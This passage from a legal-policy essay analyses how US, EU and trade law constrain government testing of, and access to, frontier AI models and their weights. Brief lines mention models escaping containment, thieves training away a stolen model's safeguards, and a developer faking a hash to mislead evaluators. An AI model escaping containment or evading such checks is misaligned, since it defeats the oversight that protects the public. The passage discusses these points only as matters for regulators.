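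Officials normally need a warrant to enter a developer's offices, but they don't need to suspect the company of anything to get one. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety, the Supreme Court held that inspectors could get a warrant by showing that a neutral inspection plan had selected the business.

The draft SAFE AI Act proposes that evaluators work inside a company for months, and getting a new warrant for each day would be impractical. The government would probably invoke the exception for "closely regulated" industries, which officials can inspect without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It excluded hotels partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

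The short history of AI regulation may not rule out warrantless inspections of AI developers. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court refused to treat the age of an industry's regulations as decisive, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never be inspected without a warrant. The same reasoning fits companies whose models can break into banks. Congress would still have to define who may inspect, what they may look at and when, because those rules take the place of a warrant. The Fourth Amendment is therefore a weak objection to a targeted order with court review, but a more serious one to permanent inspectors with an open-ended mandate.

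Access to hosting infrastructure raises a separate privacy problem because its logs contain customers' conversations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that people can keep a privacy interest in records a company holds about them, in that case records of a mobile phone's location. Officials can mostly avoid the issue by leaving customer data out of the order, since they rarely need it to find out what a model can do.

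### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and trade secrets can count as property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned data that pesticide makers had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell their products. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a federal appeals court ruling on drug prices, explains how the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data:

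- Before 1972 the law was silent about disclosure, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy.
- From 1972 to 1978 the law promised to protect trade secrets, so disclosing them could be a taking.
- After 1978 the law allowed the agency to disclose safety data, and Monsanto had accepted that condition in exchange for the right to sell.

Courts weigh takings claims by considering the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic impact, and the character of the government's action. A claim against an order to let officials test a model in confidence is weak on all three factors. The developer keeps the model and can still sell it, and competitors learn nothing.

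The claim would be much stronger if officials promised confidentiality and then published what they learned. The Defense Production Act contains such a promise. If the government released reports that developers filed under Biden's order and marked confidential, those developers would be in much the same position as Monsanto was between 1972 and 1978.

The drug case concerned how far a state can demand trade secrets in exchange for the right to sell. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report the reasons for large price increases, and it may publish trade secrets from those reports if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023, companies had reportedly claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had published none. The Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that every publication would be a taking, reasoning that companies in a heavily regulated market know the conditions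 for selling there.

xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, warns that the same reasoning would let states force out an AI company's training data. The brief cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Both disputes were about publication, however, and a confidential evaluation does not publish anything.

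A demand for a copy of the weights, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would be harder to defend. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over 47% of their crop in order to sell the rest was a taking. A developer could argue that surrendering a copy of the weights is similar, though the developer would keep the original. But the Court distinguished raisins from hazardous products such as pesticides, which companies may sell only if they disclose safety information, and a model that could help make a weapon is more like those products.

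A government might also require testing before a company uses a model internally. The developer is not asking to sell anything at that point, so the government would be offering only permission for the developer to use its own software in return for access. The Supreme Court has said that the right to build on one's own land "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit,'" and a developer could make the same argument about using its own model. The government could cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which treated a right of access for union organizers as a taking but said that health and safety inspections generally are not.

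Courts rarely block a federal taking if the owner can sue for compensation, so even a developer that won a takings claim would normally just get money. Such a claim could make access expensive for the government but would seldom prevent it.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right of people and companies not to speak, and the strength of that protection depends on the type of speech. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the government needs a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. An even more lenient test applies to purely factual, uncontroversial statements, such as a warning in an advertisement.

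In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit treated the reports on drug prices as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. One judge dissented in part, because he thought an explanation of pricing strategy was not commercial speech. The same court had been stricter in 2024, when it held that California probably could not make social networks report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.

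The Supreme Court may soon settle the question. On June 22, 2026, it asked the federal government for its view of the Oregon case, which suggests that the Court is interested. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, writes that the Court eventually takes roughly 70 to 75% of the cases in which it makes such a request, though he works for a legal foundation that supports the drug companies.

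xAI is making similar arguments about AI in its own lawsuit. It is challenging AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face." In March a federal judge refused to suspend it, and criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals," according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge also found the company unlikely to succeed with its takings claim as it had presented it, Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports.

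xAI appealed. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the summaries help consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision by the end of the year. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. A lawyer on California's side told the publication that he expected the state to win.

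Those laws make developers write and publish documents, including their own assessment of catastrophic risks, which a court could regard as opinion. An order to give officials access to a model is much less open to challenge as compelled speech, because officials type the prompts and read the answers, and the developer does not have to say anything. The developer could argue that the model's answers are the developer's own expression, but an order to let officials read the answers does not change them, whereas an order to retrain the model would. The argument is stronger if officials demand a version without refusal training that the developer has never made, because the developer would then have to retrain the model.

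The compelled-speech objection is therefore stronger against public reports than against testing, although testing is far more intrusive. If xAI or the drug companies win their cases, legislators may turn to confidential inspections because they can no longer rely on published documents.

### Fundamental rights in the EU

Under the EU's proportionality test, courts ask whether an order is suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive compared with the benefit. The European Commission cites proportionality as one reason an access decision must specify the means, components and conditions of access. A demand for a model's weights would be vulnerable to challenge if officials could learn the same things through an API.

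Judges usually leave the Commission some discretion over technical questions, so a provider would do better to propose a workable alternative than to complain about the burden. If the provider offered to let officials fine-tune the model and read its activations on the provider's servers, the Commission would find it hard to show that it needed a copy of the model. EU confidentiality rules address much of the remaining objection about trade secrets.

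The Charter also protects private life, the home and communications, and European courts have extended this protection to business premises. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, relied on it after the Commission searched its Polish and Dutch offices in 2024 while investigating foreign subsidies. LexisNexis' *EU General Court backs first FSR dawn raid* (2024) reports that the court rejected the argument as inadmissible because Nuctech had not substantiated it. The objection would be even weaker against an access decision under Article 92, which gives officials no right to enter a building.

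A demand for a copy of the weights has a closer parallel in *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), a case before the European Court of Human Rights. Norwegian tax officials ordered a company to let them copy all the data on a server it shared with two other companies. The court agreed that the order interfered with the companies' rights, but upheld it because Norwegian law contained adequate safeguards against abuse. A broad demand for digital material can therefore be lawful in Europe, but that depends on safeguards such as secure storage and deletion.

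A provider might also object that it cannot be made to help prove the case against itself. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice gave companies only a limited right to refuse. The Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove a breach, but cannot make it admit the breach. For example, officials could require OpenAI to list every time a model escaped containment, but not to confirm that it had failed in its duty to assess the risk.

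The *Orkem* rule against compelled admissions gives companies almost no protection against testing. A model's weights, like existing documents, exist whether or not the company cooperates, and officials draw their own conclusions from what the model does. Whether the rule applies is less clear if officials order the company to run a new test and explain why the model failed, because the explanation could amount to an admission. In the United States, companies have no right to refuse to provide evidence on the ground that it incriminates them.

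### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Several trade agreements limit when governments can demand the source code of foreign software. Negotiators wanted to stop countries from forcing companies to hand over their code as a condition of entering a market.

| Agreement | What it protects | Exceptions most relevant to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada), Article 19.16 | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it, when access is a condition for importing, selling or using the software | A specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
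| CPTPP (the UK, Japan, Canada and nine other founding or early members), Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, but not software for critical infrastructure | General exceptions only; governments can also require changes to code to comply with the law |
| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code of software owned by a person or company from the other side | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |

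The three agreements protect a developer only if it comes from another member country. None of them limits what the EU can demand from an American company, so they would not help OpenAI or Anthropic against an EU access decision. They could protect Mistral against a British demand, or a Canadian developer against an American one.

The USMCA exception covers most demands that follow an incident, but whether it covers routine testing is less clear. If the US government demanded code under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it could call the demand an "examination" of a particular model, and Canada could reply that a standing rule for a whole industry is not "specific."

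Critics consider the clause a serious obstacle. The Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2026) argues that Canada's labour regulators "cannot meaningfully audit" AI systems. That seems too strong for individual cases because of the exception, which the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives quotes in its criticism of the agreement. But the clause could well discourage a government from making audits compulsory for everyone.

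The USMCA exception may also not cover private evaluators, because it refers to regulatory bodies and judicial authorities, whereas the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave the testing to independent organizations. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) raises a similar concern about British agreements, because audits before release may involve bodies outside government.

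Whether these clauses cover model weights is unsettled. The Blavatnik School of Government finds it unclear how far the clauses extend beyond code to training data, algorithms and APIs. "Source code" ordinarily means text that people write, whereas weights are numbers that a training process produces and that nobody can read as instructions. The USMCA also protects algorithms, but only those "expressed in" source code, and what a model has learned is in its weights.

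Treaty interpretation starts from the words, and these favor the regulator. It also considers purpose, so a developer could argue that negotiators meant to protect the most valuable secret in a piece of software, which in an AI model is the weights. But the industry's own lobbying supports the regulator's reading. According to *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations*, a critique by the consumer group Public Citizen, the trade association CCIA wants governments barred from requesting information on weights as a condition of market access. CCIA would have less reason to ask for this if the present clause plainly barred such requests.

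Even a good argument under these agreements may not help a developer much. The agreements are mainly enforced between governments, so a company would usually have to persuade its own government to bring a dispute. Governments can also invoke national security exceptions, which fit tests for weapons or hacking abilities particularly well.

### Orders that cross borders

A regulator in Brussels may want to test a model that a Californian company runs on servers in Texas. International law lets a state set conditions for companies that do business on its territory, but its officials cannot inspect a company in another country without that country's consent. The regulator therefore has to order the company to provide access and threaten its local business if it refuses.

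The Nuctech case shows how the EU handles evidence stored abroad. The Commission demanded employees' mailboxes from servers in China, and Nuctech replied that four provisions of Chinese data and secrecy law prevented it from complying, according to A&O Shearman, a law firm. In August 2024 the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demands. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive “Dawn Raid” Powers* notes that a company can in principle rely on a conflict with foreign law. But the court saw no evidence that compliance would force the group to break Chinese law, according to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024).

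That was a preliminary ruling. The court heard the main case in April 2026, and one central question was whether data on a Chinese server counts as "accessible" to the European subsidiaries (Van Bael & Bellis (2026)). An access decision under the AI Act would largely avoid this question, because the Commission addresses the decision to the provider, which normally controls the weights wherever they are stored.

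In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make an American company with no business in Britain produce documents it held abroad, because the statute did not clearly give the office that power. A future British law on model access would therefore need to state that it applies overseas.

China's justice ministry responded to the Nuctech investigation on May 15, 2026, by designating the Commission's measures as unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction, the first use of a new regulation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026). The ministry forbade anyone to comply with the measures. In August it did the same for an EU investigation of the retailer JD.com, as Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reported.

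A Chinese AI developer that received an access decision could face a similar ban. The developer would have better proof of a legal conflict than Nuctech offered in 2024, when no such ban existed. The Commission could still test any Chinese model with published weights, so the ban would matter mainly for closed models.

The United States could achieve much the same result with export controls. In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed with a letter to Anthropic that it can impose a license requirement on particular models within hours. If it required a license to send weights to the Commission and then refused one, the developer would have to break either American or European law. Bringing EU officials to California would not necessarily help, because US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States.

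Access through an API would be legally safer because the evaluators would not receive the weights, though the department's letter to Anthropic also covered remote use.

The duty under EU law would apply despite a US ban, but a large fine would be harder to justify, especially if the provider had applied for a license and offered other ways to test the model. The Commission could still restrict the model in Europe on the ground that it could not establish whether the model was safe. Two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a license for official evaluators, but neither the provider nor a court can make them do so.

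### Copies of the weights as targets

Developers also object that every copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. A simple calculation shows why the least secure copy matters most. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year, and an agency that holds a copy has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is:

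1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6%

In this invented example, the agency's copy would multiply the risk about sixfold, however well the developer protected its own copy. If three governments each held a copy with the same 5% risk, the total risk would be about 15%.

Intelligence agencies have lost dangerous software before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Within weeks, hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. If someone stole the weights of a model that finds software flaws by itself, the damage could last longer, because the thief could train away the model's safeguards and keep finding new flaws.

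Courts are unlikely to treat this risk as a complete defense. A developer could instead cite it to argue that a demand for a copy of the model is disproportionate under EU law or unreasonable under US law. The risk significantly strengthens that argument, provided that a safer form of access would give officials the same information.

Governments could usually inspect a model on the developer's own systems, through the kind of controlled interface that Casper and colleagues described. This wouldn't add another place from which the weights could be stolen, but the interface itself would need protection because an intruder who took over an evaluator's account might misuse the model.

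This arrangement leaves the developer in control of the computers, so officials need a way to check that they are testing the right model. They could compare a cryptographic hash of the model they are testing with a hash of the model that serves customers. A hash is a short code computed from the weights file that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. But a dishonest company could report a false hash unless officials compute it themselves or the chips can certify it.

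The government also has secrets to protect. The tests under the June 2026 executive order are classified, and questions about nuclear weapons could themselves be dangerous, so an agency may not want to run them on a company's servers, even with the logs switched off. Officials could instead run the tests on sealed computers at the developer's premises, while the company controls what leaves the building. That would cost more than an ordinary API, but for most tests it would remove the need for the government to hold its own copy of the model.

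Copying a model is easier to justify when officials have evidence that the developer is deceiving them, or when the developer might destroy the model before they can examine it. A court could then allow one copy, held in a secure facility for a limited time. The security objection to copying does not apply when the developer has already published the weights.
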